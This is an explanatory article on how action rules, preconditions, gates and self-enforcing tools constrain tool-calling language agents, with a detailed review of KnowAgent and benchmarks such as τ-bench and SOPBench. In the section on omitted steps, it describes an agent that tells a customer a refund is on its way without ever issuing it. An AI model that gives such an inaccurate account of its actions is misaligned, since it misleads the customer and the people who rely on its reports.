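# Valid-action rules for language agents: do they prevent invalid and out-of-order tool calls?

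## What makes an agent's action invalid or out of order?

A language agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by using software functions, called tools. A tool might search a database, send an email or move money. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names one function and gives its arguments. The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and then either writes the next call or ends the run with an answer.

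A customer-service agent might make tool calls that should not run, such as refunding an order that has not arrived yet or paying out before the customer has agreed to the amount. One remedy is to write action rules that specify which actions the agent may take and in what order, and then enforce them. How well this works depends a good deal on the kind of mistake, and "invalid" covers several kinds.

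### The agent loop

A survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, puts the loop into formal terms. At each step the model receives the history so far: the task, its earlier calls and what came back. It then picks a tool *d* with arguments *u*, or finishes. Running the call in the current state *s* produces some feedback *f* and a new state *s′*:

Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s′*)

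The state is the set of facts that hold in the environment at a given moment, such as the contents of a shop's database. The trace is the ordered record of the agent's calls and their results in one run. The agent learns about the state only through the trace, which can be out of date. For example, if a warehouse worker cancels an order just after the agent looks it up, the trace still shows the old status while the database holds the new one.

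Developers describe each tool to the model in a schema, which lists the tool's name, purpose and arguments. Babu and Iyer (2026) point out in *Contract2Tool* that a schema specifies how to call a tool but not when the call is appropriate. To fill that gap, they borrow an idea from classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal.

### Preconditions and effects

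The idea goes back to *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a robot-planning program from the Stanford Research Institute. It describes each action by its name, preconditions and effects. The precondition is a logical formula, and the action is applicable whenever that formula follows from the known facts. For example, the robot can push a box from one place to another only if the robot and the box are both at the starting place. The effects consist of an add list and a delete list. When the robot moves from *a* to *b*, the planner deletes the fact that the robot is at *a* and adds the fact that it is at *b*. The planner assumes that all other facts stay the same, so it doesn't have to prove after every step that other objects haven't moved.

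Planning researchers later agreed on a common notation for such descriptions, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use it to check language agents. They write γ(*s*, *a*) for the state that results from action *a* in state *s*, and leave γ undefined where the action is impossible. Three definitions follow:

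- An action *a* is applicable in *s* if γ(*s*, *a*) is defined.
- A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ is executable if each action is applicable in the state that the previous one produced.
- A plan is valid if it is executable and its last state satisfies the goal.

A valid run must be executable and also reach the goal. A rule about preconditions can make a run executable, but that alone doesn't guarantee it will reach the goal.

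### A refund agent with four tools

This example simplifies the store policy in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents. An agent handles refunds with four tools.

| Tool | What must hold before the call | What the call changes |
|---|---|---|
| identify_customer | Nothing | The trace contains the customer's identity |
| read_order | The trace contains the identity, and the order belongs to that customer | The trace contains the order's status and price |
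| obtain_confirmation | The trace contains the status and price | If the customer agrees, the trace contains a "yes" to refunding this order for this amount |
| issue_refund | The trace contains that "yes", and the order's status in the database is "delivered" | The status changes from "delivered" to "refunded" |

Most of these preconditions concern the trace, but the one requiring the status "delivered" concerns the state. In the last row, the delete list removes that status once the refund has gone through, so a second refund of the same order fails its precondition.

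### Six ways to go wrong

The simplest failure is a malformed call, in which the agent names a tool that does not exist, leaves out the order number, or puts a word where the amount belongs. The program can reject such a call before anything runs, so it does no harm. Malformed calls also seem to cause few failures. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) went through 170 failed agent runs by hand and marked the first error in each run that the agent did not recover from. That error was a malformed call in only one run.

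A forbidden transition is a pair of actions in which the second may not directly follow the first. Suppose the shop allows issue_refund only directly after obtain_confirmation. An agent that reads the order and immediately issues the refund breaks this rule, and a checker can detect this from the name of the previous call alone. Transition rules are therefore easy to write and check, but they can allow wrong actions and block correct ones. If the customer confirms a refund for order A and the agent then refunds order B, the rule allows it because the tool names are in a permitted order. If the customer confirms and then asks a quick question about a different order, and the agent looks that order up before refunding, the rule rejects a correct refund, which is called a false block.

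The agent may also make all four calls in the right sequence and still fail because the state doesn't meet a precondition. The order might be "pending", or a colleague might have refunded it a minute ago. A checker has to look at the database to catch this, because it can't tell from the names of the calls. This was the most common way to fail in the planning tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, which ranged from stacking blocks to assigning hospital beds. Agents could inspect the state at any time, and one inapplicable action ended the run. Between 66% and 68% of the runs on solvable tasks ended that way, depending on the agent's design. In 58% of the runs in which an agent acted, it never queried the state. The models were from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 generation, without training for long reasoning, so these rates may well be too high for current models.

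A call can also be correct but made too early. The refund agent asks the customer to confirm before it has read the order, and gets a "yes" to an amount it never looked up. *PRISM* (2026), which covers 35 conversational agents in companies, describes a similar case in which an agent asks why the customer wants to cancel before checking whether the customer is eligible to cancel. A misordered action like this usually breaks a precondition too, so a checker may report both failures in the same words. But after a premature call, the agent should do the missing step and then make the same call again, whereas after trying to refund a pending order, it should abandon the refund.

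Not every departure from the usual order is a mistake, though. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of making a slide presentation about the year's most popular film. One tool creates the presentation, one fetches the film ranking, one looks up details of the film and one turns the details into slides. The only ordering constraints are that the details depend on the ranking, and the slides depend on both the details and the presentation. The agent can create the presentation first, later, or in parallel with another step, which leaves five acceptable paths. An action rule that prescribed a single sequence would reject the other four.

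An omitted step is one that the agent never takes. For example, the refund agent identifies the customer, reads the order and pays without ever asking for confirmation. At the moment of payment, this looks the same as a call made too early, because no checker can tell whether the agent would have asked afterwards. Blocking the payment is right in both cases. But the agent can also omit the last step. If it gets the customer's confirmation, tells them that the money is on its way, and never calls issue_refund, there is no call to block.

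Omissions appear to be common. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turned written manuals into automatic checks on the trace, such as "this call must occur" or "this call must come before that one", and ran six models on 285 tasks. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% failed because a call was missing, either one that was required or one that an ordering rule referred to. This figure somewhat overstates omissions, since a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments also counted as missing. *Beyond State Machines* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when four models carried out a three-step procedure for assigning a network address. The agents repeated calls, stopped early and used tools from outside the procedure. None of the 800 runs contained all the required calls in the wrong order, though the procedure was very short.

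Finally, a permitted call can still be wrong. For example, a customer might have two delivered orders, and the agent refunds the one she wanted to keep. If she said "yes" without reading the order number, every precondition holds. A similar error occurred in τ-bench, where a simulated customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter. The agent picked the wrong lamp from the stock list, and the customer approved it without checking. Yao and colleagues sorted 36 failed runs of a GPT-4o agent in the retail part of the test and attributed 55% to wrong arguments or wrong information given to the customer. Action rules do little to prevent such errors, because the right and wrong lamps are both in stock and available for exchange.

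### Five places where a rule can act

Developers can apply the same rule at five points between the written policy and the database.

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it in the prompt, which the model reads along with the task. This can change behaviour a great deal, but nothing in the program prevents the model from writing a forbidden call. In their tests, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues warned the agent in its instructions that an inapplicable action would end the run, and advised it to query the state when unsure. About two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks still ended with an inapplicable action.

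A second option is to put the rules into the training data. Developers collect traces, discard those that break the rules, and train the model further on the rest. KnowAgent, a method from 2024, uses an action knowledge base (a stored list of actions and the rules that govern them) both in the prompt and to filter training traces. This training makes forbidden calls less likely, but not impossible, and it is hard to say how far the effect carries over to situations unlike those in the traces.

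A program can also enforce rules while the model generates its output. The model writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Constrained decoding removes every token that would break a required format, so the model can choose only from the rest. If the format includes the tool schemas, the model cannot leave out a required argument or invent a tool name. If the program also updates the list of permitted tool names after each call, it can exclude forbidden transitions. Rules that depend on facts about the state are harder to enforce this way, because the program must fetch those facts before the model starts writing the call.

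A related approach limits which tools the model sees instead of which tokens it can generate. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes a filter that compares each tool's preconditions and effects with the current state and the goal, then shows the model only the tools needed for the next step. The filter considers the goal because a tool may be executable without being useful. Hiding a tool should make the model less likely to call it early, but it prevents the call only if the program also rejects calls to hidden tools.

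The fourth place is a gate, a program that checks each finished call before execution. It compares the call with the rules, the trace and if necessary the database, then lets it run or rejects it. Because the gate has access to the actual arguments, it can detect that the confirmation was for order A and the refund is for order B. The gate's definite rules matter. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tried using a second call to the same model to critique each proposed action. This critic had access only to the history and could not query the state. Precondition violations ended 66% of the runs on solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it, while the share of runs that used up their call budget rose from 0.6% to 15%. They recommend a sound validator instead, which would turn each violation into an error message that the agent can respond to. They consider it an open question whether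 the agent would then reach the goal.

The last place to check a rule is inside the tool, where the function tests its own preconditions and returns an error if they fail, whoever calls it. A self-enforcing tool does this for the rules that apply to it, while a policy-permissive tool runs any well-formed call. Real tools can enforce some rules and not others. In τ-bench, the function for exchanging items returns an error unless the order's status is "delivered", but it does not check that the customer has given an explicit "yes". That requirement appears only in the policy and the function's description.

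Developers can go further and put the whole procedure into one tool, so the model makes a single call and ordinary code performs the steps. Garigipati and colleagues found that this arrangement produced the fewest errors of the four they compared. The remaining errors were mainly repeated calls to the combined tool, mostly by the smallest model. This approach also handles steps omitted in the middle, which a gate can only detect. It is less flexible, though, because someone has to write the code for each procedure in advance.

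Rules in the prompt and in the training data only make violations less likely. Constrained decoding, gates and checks inside the tool can rule them out if the rule is encoded correctly, the check uses current facts, and the agent can't bypass it. For example, a gate will approve a second refund if it reads a copy of the database that predates the first.

### How τ-bench and τ²-bench score an agent

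Much of the evidence on these methods comes from τ-bench and its successor. In τ-bench, an agent serves customers of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks), using tools that read and change a database and following a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see. Each task has exactly one correct final database, and the agent succeeds if it produces that database and gives the customer the information the task requires. Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds 114 mobile-phone support tasks, in which the simulated customer also has tools and must, for instance, switch off airplane mode when the agent asks. The score for these tasks depends on conditions in the final state, such as whether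 the customer's mobile service works again.

Both benchmarks thus mainly measure task success, meaning whether the run reached the required result, rather than compliance, the degree to which the trace satisfies the rules. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can issue a return without the customer's confirmation and still receive full marks, because the final database is the same either way. Anand and colleagues built their checks on the trace for this reason. A run can also comply with the rules but fail the task. If a gate rejects a premature refund and the agent then gives up, the forbidden call never runs, but a customer who was entitled to the money does not get it.

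## How does an action knowledge base guide an agent, and what did it change?

In *KnowAgent*, Zhu, Qiao and colleagues listed the actions for a task and specified which actions may follow each one. They gave these rules to the model as text, then trained it on its own successful traces. They released the paper in March 2024 and published a revised version in the Findings of NAACL in April 2025.

KnowAgent is meant to reduce "planning hallucination", in which a model produces unnecessary or conflicting sequences of actions. One example is a mistake of order, where an agent tries to look up information without having searched for anything. Another is a mistake about the state of the environment, where an agent tries to pick an apple from a table without checking that the table and the apple are there. KnowAgent's rules deal mainly with order, and in one of its two test tasks they forbid surprisingly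 little.

### Which action may follow which

For each task, the action knowledge base holds a set *E* of actions that the agent can take and a set *R* of action rules. Each rule has the form *a*ᵢ → *a*ⱼ and permits action *a*ⱼ directly after action *a*ᵢ. Zhu and colleagues drafted the rules with GPT-4 and revised them by hand.

One of the two tasks is HotpotQA, a collection of about 113,000 questions that require the agent to combine several facts from Wikipedia. The agent has four actions:

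- Search takes a topic and returns results from the Bing search engine.
- Retrieve takes a name and returns the first paragraph of the Wikipedia article with that title. If there is no such article, it returns similar names.
- Lookup takes a keyword and returns the next sentence that contains it, in the last passage that Search or Retrieve successfully found.
- Finish gives the answer and ends the run.

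The table shows the complete rule graph. Each row is the agent's previous action, with Start standing for the beginning of the run.

| Previous action | Search next? | Retrieve next? | Lookup next? | Finish next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lookup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The graph forbids only two of the 16 possible transitions, Start to Lookup and Start to Finish, so any path that begins with Search or Retrieve satisfies the rules. The agent could still run the same search ten times in a row, or search for one person and then answer a question about another.

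Lookup cannot work as a first action because there is no passage to search yet. Starting with Finish can produce a correct answer if the model answers from memory. A developer who wants answers to rest on evidence has reason to forbid this, but a gate that enforced the rule would sometimes reject a correct answer.

The rules also let some impossible actions through, because they specify actions but not states. For example, if the agent's first search finds nothing, the graph still permits Lookup, even though there is no passage to look in. Lookup needs a successfully found passage, and the prompt includes this requirement, so an attentive model might avoid the mistake. But a checker that only compares action names with the graph would miss it. To catch it, the developer would have to represent successful and failed searches as separate nodes, or add a precondition that the trace contains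 a passage.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the rules with a question about which of two hospitals is the largest private hospital in Washington, D.C. One agent used ReAct, a common prompting method in which the model writes a short thought before each action. It began with Lookup and received an error message, then searched for the literal words "question rephrased" and finished with the answer "not possible". The KnowAgent version searched for each hospital in turn and answered correctly. Zhu and colleagues trace the failure to a Lookup followed by a Search, but their graph permits that transition. The graph forbids starting with Lookup, but it allows the pointless search and giving up early.

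### Household rules are closer to preconditions

The other task is ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. There are six types of task, such as putting an object somewhere, heating or cleaning it, or examining it under a lamp. "Receptacle" is the general word for anything that can hold an object, from a shelf to a microwave. For heating tasks, the prompt contains these rules:

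| Rule | What the prompt adds in words |
|---|---|
| Goto → Open | The agent must go to a receptacle before opening it. This applies only if the receptacle is closed. |
| Goto or Open → Take | The agent must be at the receptacle, and must open it first if it is closed. |
| Goto or Take → Put | Putting an object down can follow going to the receptacle or taking the object. |
| Put → Heat | The object must be in or on the receptacle before the agent heats it there. |

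These rules constrain the agent throughout the run. They also include arguments and, in the explanations, facts about the state, such as whether a cupboard is closed. A plain list of permitted transitions could not express that condition.

Even so, the rules leave gaps. Read literally, the rule for Put lets the agent walk to a shelf and put down an object it never picked up. *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* (Qiao, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact list of ALFWorld's commands. In that list, the agent can take an object only if its hands are empty, and can put down only an object it is holding. If a precondition fails, the environment returns "Nothing happens".

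ALFWorld's commands are thus self-enforcing tools. An invalid action wastes a step but doesn't break anything in the household. The rules can help the agent waste fewer steps and finish within its step limit, which is a different benefit from preventing a wrongful refund.

### What the model writes at each step

Zhu and colleagues convert the rules to text and put them in the model's prompt. The prompt begins with the task and an overview of the rules. It then defines each action, explains how to build a path through the graph, and shows example runs. For HotpotQA, the overview contains lines such as "Search:(Search, Retrieve, Lookup, Finish)", followed by the same rule in ordinary English.

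At each step, the model first writes an ActionPath, which lists the actions it has taken since Start. It then writes a thought about what to do next, followed by the action. ReAct works the same way but without the ActionPath.

In one example, the question is which of two *SpongeBob SquarePants* episodes aired first. The path at the first step is "Start". The model identifies Search and Retrieve as the adjacent actions and searches for one of the episodes. Later, the path lists searches for both episodes, and the model finishes with the correct one. Repeating the path should make it easier for the model to find its current place in the graph, which it might otherwise have to work out from several pages of search results.

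This design has two weaknesses. The path lists actions and their arguments but not whether they succeeded, so it doesn't help with the failed search described above. The model also writes the path itself, and the method doesn't use a program to check it against the real trace. In the conference version of the *SpongeBob* example, the path at step 4 lists only two earlier actions, although three steps came before it. The figure may just be abbreviated, but a model could make the same omission in a real run.

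The mathematics shows how the rules affect the agent's choice. Let *H*ₜ be the history at step *t*, *P*ₜ the path, *T*ₜ the thought and *A*ₜ the action. The model generates the action token by token:

p(*A*ₜ | *H*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *T*ₜ) = ∏ⱼ π(*A*ₜ,ⱼ | *H*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *T*ₜ, *A*ₜ,₍<ⱼ₎)

Here *A*ₜ,ⱼ is the *j*-th token of the action, *A*ₜ,₍<ⱼ₎ is the tokens before it, and π is the probability that the model assigns to a token. The formula has no term that removes forbidden actions, so the rules affect the choice of action only through the prompt and through later training, which changes π.

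The KnowAgent paper does not describe masked decoding, a form of constrained decoding, although some machine-written summaries of it do. KnowAgent also has no check that blocks invalid or out-of-order actions before they run. If the model writes Lookup as its first action, the program sends it to the environment, as it would for a ReAct agent.

### Training on successful traces

The second half of the method is a training loop, which Zhu and colleagues call knowledgeable self-learning:

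1. The untrained model *M*₀ attempts a set of training tasks with the rules in its prompt. For HotpotQA there are 500 questions, and for ALFWorld there are 85 tasks of each type.
2. A program keeps the traces that led to a correct result. For HotpotQA, it also discards traces that contain invalid or misordered actions.
3. The developers fine-tune *M*₀ on the remaining traces, which produces *M*₁.
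4. *M*₁ attempts the same tasks again. The program filters the new traces and merges them with those from the previous round. If it has two traces for the same task, it keeps the shorter one.
5. The developers fine-tune *M*₁ on the merged set to produce *M*₂, and repeat the process until the improvement becomes small.

The algorithm as written measures improvement on the test set, which would let test results influence when training stops. The main experiments avoid most of this problem by fixing the number of training rounds at two.

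The filter acts only on training traces, not while the trained agent works on a test question. The README that the research group zjunlp published with the code describes filtering and merging as a separate script, which developers run on saved traces before the next round of fine-tuning.

It is also unclear how much the rules contributed to the filtering. For ALFWorld, the program selects traces by outcome alone. For HotpotQA, a trace with a correct answer can violate the graph only at its first action. The agent might have answered from memory, or started with a useless Lookup and then recovered. There were probably few such traces, though Zhu and colleagues do not report the number. In an earlier workshop version, they reported roughly 100 to 200 correct traces out of 500 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Most of the selection therefore came from discarding wrong answers, which a developer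 can do without action rules.

The merging step favours efficiency, which seems reasonable for a household task, where a shorter trace usually contains less wandering. But in a question-answering task, the shorter of two traces might be the one in which the agent skipped a useful check and guessed correctly. The HotpotQA rules would not remove such a trace, because they permit Finish after a single search.

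### Results with Llama 2

Zhu and colleagues tested KnowAgent on three sizes of Llama 2, an open model family that Meta released in 2023. They compared it with several other methods, of which three are most useful for judging the rules:

- ReAct uses prompting alone. The model alternates between thoughts and actions, with no rule graph or extra training.
- Reflexion also uses prompting. The model reviews its earlier trace in writing, and then plans again with this feedback.
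- FireAct fine-tunes the model on traces from GPT-4, which was a much stronger model than Llama 2. It does not use an action knowledge base.

The HotpotQA column gives the F1 score on 300 test questions. F1 measures how closely the words of the agent's answer match the reference answer. The ALFWorld columns give the percentage of tasks completed, out of 140 "seen" tasks and 134 "unseen" tasks. The unseen tasks test whether the agent can generalise.

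| Model | Method | HotpotQA | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | ReAct | 20.80 | 1.43 | 0.75 |
| 7B | Reflexion | 29.54 | 2.86 | 2.24 |
| 7B | FireAct | 32.13 | 27.86 | 25.38 |
| 7B | KnowAgent | 33.47 | 29.26 | 29.35 |
| 13B | ReAct | 24.17 | 13.58 | 9.70 |
| 13B | Reflexion | 36.70 | 18.57 | 17.16 |
| 13B | FireAct | 38.26 | 47.86 | 50.37 |
| 13B | KnowAgent | 39.26 | 54.29 | 58.71 |
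| 70B | ReAct | 36.83 | 41.43 | 37.31 |
| 70B | Reflexion | 43.33 | 49.29 | 47.01 |
| 70B | FireAct | 48.04 | 77.85 | 77.61 |
| 70B | KnowAgent | 48.14 | 77.14 | 78.36 |

KnowAgent's large gains are over methods without training. On HotpotQA, it beats FireAct by about one point with the two smaller models and by a tenth of a point with the largest. Its clearest advantage over FireAct is on ALFWorld with the 13B model, where it completed about 11 more of the 134 unseen tasks. With the 70B model, each method beats the other by one task in one of ALFWorld's two parts.

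KnowAgent achieved this with traces from the model it was training, whereas FireAct needed a stronger model as a teacher. KnowAgent's approach is an advantage for developers without access to a stronger model. On HotpotQA, KnowAgent used fewer than 300 traces per round, and FireAct used 500. Because the two methods differ in both their rules and their training data, the comparison cannot show what the rules contributed.

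The average scores hide larger differences between easy and hard questions. With the 13B model, KnowAgent scored lower than FireAct on easy questions (46.97 against 51.95) but higher on hard ones (33.22 against 28.88). With the 70B model, KnowAgent scored higher on easy questions (56.75 against 51.96) but lower on hard ones (37.76 against 44.60). Zhu and colleagues suggest that KnowAgent's long prompts and paths hinder it when a question needs several steps of reasoning. That is plausible, but there were only 100 questions at each level, so some of the reversal could be chance.

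Zhu and colleagues also point out that KnowAgent, using the 13B and 70B models, beat GPT-4 on ALFWorld. GPT-4 completed 38.81% of the unseen tasks, but it used ReAct prompting and was not trained on the household tasks. FireAct, which has no action rules, also beat GPT-4 with the same two models, so the rules were not needed to beat it.

### Did the agents break fewer rules?

Zhu and colleagues counted wrong actions in only one setting, HotpotQA with the 13B model. They define an invalid action as one that breaks the action rules, and a misordered action as one that does not fit the logical sequence.

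| Method | Invalid actions | Misordered actions | HotpotQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 2.08% | 3.54% | 24.17 |
| Reflexion | 6.87% | 3.87% | 36.70 |
| KnowAgent | 0.35% | 1.23% | 39.26 |

KnowAgent's rate of invalid actions was about a sixth of ReAct's, and its rate of misordered actions was about a third, which fits the method's purpose. However, these errors were already rare with ReAct, and the counts behind the percentages may be small. None of the rates corresponds to a whole number of the 300 test questions, so they are presumably shares of all actions. If a typical run had three actions, like the hospital example, KnowAgent's invalid-action rate of 0.35% would be about three actions in the entire test, compared with about 19 for ReAct.

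The definition of a misordered action is also rather vague. The rule graph constrains only the first action, so it cannot be used to identify misordered actions later in the run. Zhu and colleagues must have used some other standard of logical order, but they do not state it. Another researcher could check a trace against the graph and get the same count of forbidden transitions, but might count misordered actions differently.

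An agent can break the action rules more often and still answer more accurately. Reflexion produced invalid actions at over three times ReAct's rate, and slightly more misordered ones, but its score was more than 12 points higher, apparently because reviewing an earlier attempt helped the model find answers.

Fine-tuning itself may also explain part of KnowAgent's lower violation rates, since training on successful traces can teach a model what a normal run looks like even without rules. ReAct and Reflexion were not fine-tuned. FireAct would have been the natural comparison, but Zhu and colleagues left it out because FireAct's HotpotQA agent uses only Search and Finish. They do not report violation rates for KnowAgent before training, or for a model trained the same way without the rules.

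### How much did the rules themselves contribute?

The best evidence for the rules is a test without fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues gave the 13B model the KnowAgent prompt for ALFWorld and compared it with ReAct. Success rose from 13.58% to 30.00% on seen tasks and from 9.70% to 38.06% on unseen tasks (from 13 completed tasks to 51). Training then raised success further, to 54.29% on seen tasks and 58.71% on unseen tasks.

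This test separates the effect of the prompt from that of the training, but it does not isolate the rules, because the KnowAgent prompt also explains the household in plain language and asks the model to record its path (the ActionPath). A weak model might benefit from being told that it has to open a closed cupboard, whether or not this is stated as a formal rule, and it might also benefit from the ActionPath alone. Separating these effects would require testing the rules and the ActionPath each without the other.

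Zhu and colleagues compared HotpotQA scores with and without the action knowledge, before training and after one and two rounds of training. The version with action knowledge scored higher at each point for all three model sizes, and the gap grew with more rounds. They explain this as a virtuous cycle in which the rules lead to better traces, and training on those traces helps the model apply the rules.

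Before training, the ablation measures the effect of the rules in the prompt. In later rounds it also reflects differences in the training traces, because the model with rules may produce different traces and a different filter selects them. The growing gap could come from the filter or from the prompt that produced the traces. Zhu and colleagues did not test a version that kept the rules in the prompt and removed them only from the filter.

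The large gain from the HotpotQA rules is also somewhat odd, because they forbid only two opening moves. Perhaps a weak model often went wrong at the first step. But the action knowledge also lists the available actions at each step. This may help a model use the tools better, for example by following a search with Retrieve or Lookup, even though no rule requires it.

### Permitted paths that led to wrong answers

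With the 13B model, KnowAgent had very few invalid or misordered actions, but its average HotpotQA score was 39.26 out of 100. Zhu and colleagues describe two types of error that account for some of the points it lost.

The first is an inconsistency error, in which the answer does not match the question. In one example, the agent had to find how many major-label songs the songwriter Gary Harrison had written. The question also mentioned that the singer Bryan White had recorded some of his work. The agent searched for Harrison and found the correct figure, over 300. It then searched for White and answered "Bryan White."

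In a summarization error, the agent finds the necessary information but draws the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a question asked whether Ruggero Deodato and Alejandro Springall were both film directors. The agent searched for each. The result for Springall described him as a film director and producer, but the agent noted only that he was a producer and answered "no".

In both cases, the agent's path was Start, Search, Search, Finish, the same path it took when it answered the hospital question correctly. No rule about the order of these actions could accept the correct run and reject the other two, because the difference lies in how the model read the search results. Zhu and colleagues attribute such errors to weak reasoning and memory over long texts. They do not report how often each type of error occurred, so we cannot tell how many of the wrong answers better action rules might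 have prevented.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend that researchers report whether an agent's actions were executable and how its runs failed, as well as whether they succeeded. The KnowAgent experiments include violation rates for one model on HotpotQA, but none for ALFWorld, where the rules are more demanding. They also don't show how many runs both followed the rules and succeeded, or whether a rule violation caused a run to fail.

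### Later tests on newer models

In *Agent Planning with World Knowledge Model*, Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested KnowAgent on three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as a baseline for their own method. They used KnowAgent's original ALFWorld prompt and wrote similar prompts for WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld, a set of elementary science experiments.

One of their other baselines was ETO, which first trains a model on expert traces and then trains it to prefer successful traces to failed ones. ETO uses no action rules. They also tested a model that had learned only from expert traces. The results for Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, are average scores out of 100:

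| Task | Expert traces only | KnowAgent | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen | 63.57 | 70.44 | 66.84 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 69.40 | 70.72 | 71.43 |
| WebShop | 56.98 | 61.28 | 64.09 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 52.78 | 59.32 | 58.17 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 50.32 | 47.24 | 51.85 |

KnowAgent scored almost seven points higher than plain training in the seen parts of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. In the unseen parts, it scored about one point higher on ALFWorld and three points lower on ScienceWorld. Results were broadly similar with the other two models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. ETO scored higher than KnowAgent in the unseen parts of both tasks with all three models, though sometimes only by a point or so. With Llama 2, by contrast, KnowAgent had its largest lead on unseen household tasks. The quality of the newly written rules may also have affected the WebShop and ScienceWorld results.

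Qiao, Fang and colleagues also counted the ALFWorld runs that contained at least one invalid action, whether or not the run succeeded. On seen tasks, this was 33.57% of runs for KnowAgent, which has explicit rules, and 34.29% for ETO, which doesn't, a difference of a single run. On unseen tasks, KnowAgent's share was higher, at 44.78% compared with 36.57% for ETO.

These much higher figures are not comparable with the 0.35% from HotpotQA, which appears to be a rate per action rather than per run. KnowAgent's runs on unseen ALFWorld tasks averaged about 25 steps. If mistakes were independent, an invalid action in about 2.4% of steps would be enough to affect 45% of such runs.

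However, an invalid action in ALFWorld often did not make the task fail. KnowAgent completed between 63% and 71% of the unseen tasks, depending on the model. Since 45% of its runs contained an invalid action, at least 7% of runs must have succeeded despite one. The environment returned a message that nothing had happened, and the agent carried on. With policy-permissive tools, some of these mistakes might have changed the state.

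In another comparison in 2025, Qiao, Qiu and colleagues replaced KnowAgent's self-learning loop with direct fine-tuning on the same correct traces they used for their own method. They therefore tested the rules and the ActionPath but not the complete system. On ALFWorld with Llama-3.1-8B, KnowAgent completed 75.37% of the tasks and ETO 78.36%, a difference of four tasks. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, KnowAgent was three tasks ahead, with 73.88% against 71.64%. On WebShop, ETO was about two points ahead with both models.

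Qiao, Qiu and colleagues also examined whether the agents could transfer what they had learned to new types of task. They trained the agents on placing, cleaning and examining objects, then tested them on heating an object, cooling an object and placing two objects. KnowAgent completed none of the new tasks. ETO completed 5.88% of the two-object tasks and none of the others. KnowAgent's knowledge base contains rules for all three new types. If the test prompts included them, the model failed to use rules that it could read but had not been trained on. The researchers blame overfitting, which means that training had tied the agents too closely to the patterns in their examples.

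KnowSelf trains the model to ask for written advice only when it seems to need it. With Llama-3.1-8B, it completed 84.33% of the tasks while using advice for about 15% of its actions, whereas KnowAgent had its rules available for every action. This suggests that repeating all the rules at every step is not the most effective way to use them. It does not prove that fewer rules are better, because the two methods use different knowledge and training.

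These later comparisons deserve some caution because each paper presented a new method, and the researchers may have put more effort into tuning it than into tuning KnowAgent, the older baseline. Several of them had also worked on KnowAgent, though, which probably helped them run it correctly.

Much of the original evidence is also out of date because models have improved. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o with ReAct prompting completed 76.12% of the ALFWorld tasks, one more task than KnowAgent did with its specially trained Llama model. ALFWorld can still be hard for small models. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports 65.7% success on a first attempt and 84.3% within five for a new method running on Gemma-4-26B-A4B. In one example, the agent learned from experience that it had to focus on an object before picking it up, and its controller then assigned a higher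 predicted cost to picking the object up before focusing on it than after. This treats the precondition as a matter of degree, whereas KnowAgent states it as a rule. The later tests of KnowAgent used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a current frontier model would gain from reading the same rules.

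## Do current models obey action rules that are only written in the prompt?

Current models mostly obey rules that are only written in the prompt, but not reliably. In tests published in July 2026, researchers gave language models a bank's rules in the prompt, with nothing to stop a forbidden call. Qwen3.7-Plus handled 86% of the requests correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 70%. Wording the same rules more clearly raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 86%. In 2025, many models scored between 30% and 50% on the benchmark these tests came from, so gates and constrained decoding now have to beat a stronger baseline.

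Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. SOPBench and SOP-Bench are separate benchmarks that both test how well agents follow standard operating procedures (SOPs), the written instructions that organisations use for routine work. CCTU tests whether agents can answer questions while obeying many restrictions at once.

### SOPBench: check first, then act

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) released *AgentOrca* in March, with 663 tasks in five domains. Their expanded version, *SOPBench*, followed in June and has over 900 tasks and 167 tools in seven customer-service domains.

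In each task, a user requests a service, such as scheduling a driving test. The prompt lists the constraints that the agent must verify with other tools before it provides the service. For the driving test, the user must be at least 16 and must have passed a knowledge test. Some services require all the constraints to be met, some require at least one, and some require the agent to verify them in a fixed order. The checks can also have preconditions.

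The tools run whatever the agent calls, but a second copy of the environment contains the same rules as code. The agent passes a task only if it meets three conditions:

- It never calls a service whose constraints do not hold.
- The final database matches the one that the coded rules produce.
- The trace contains every required check before the service.

An agent that guesses correctly without checking fails the last condition. Li and colleagues also vary which constraints hold, so the agent should perform the service in some tasks and refuse in others.

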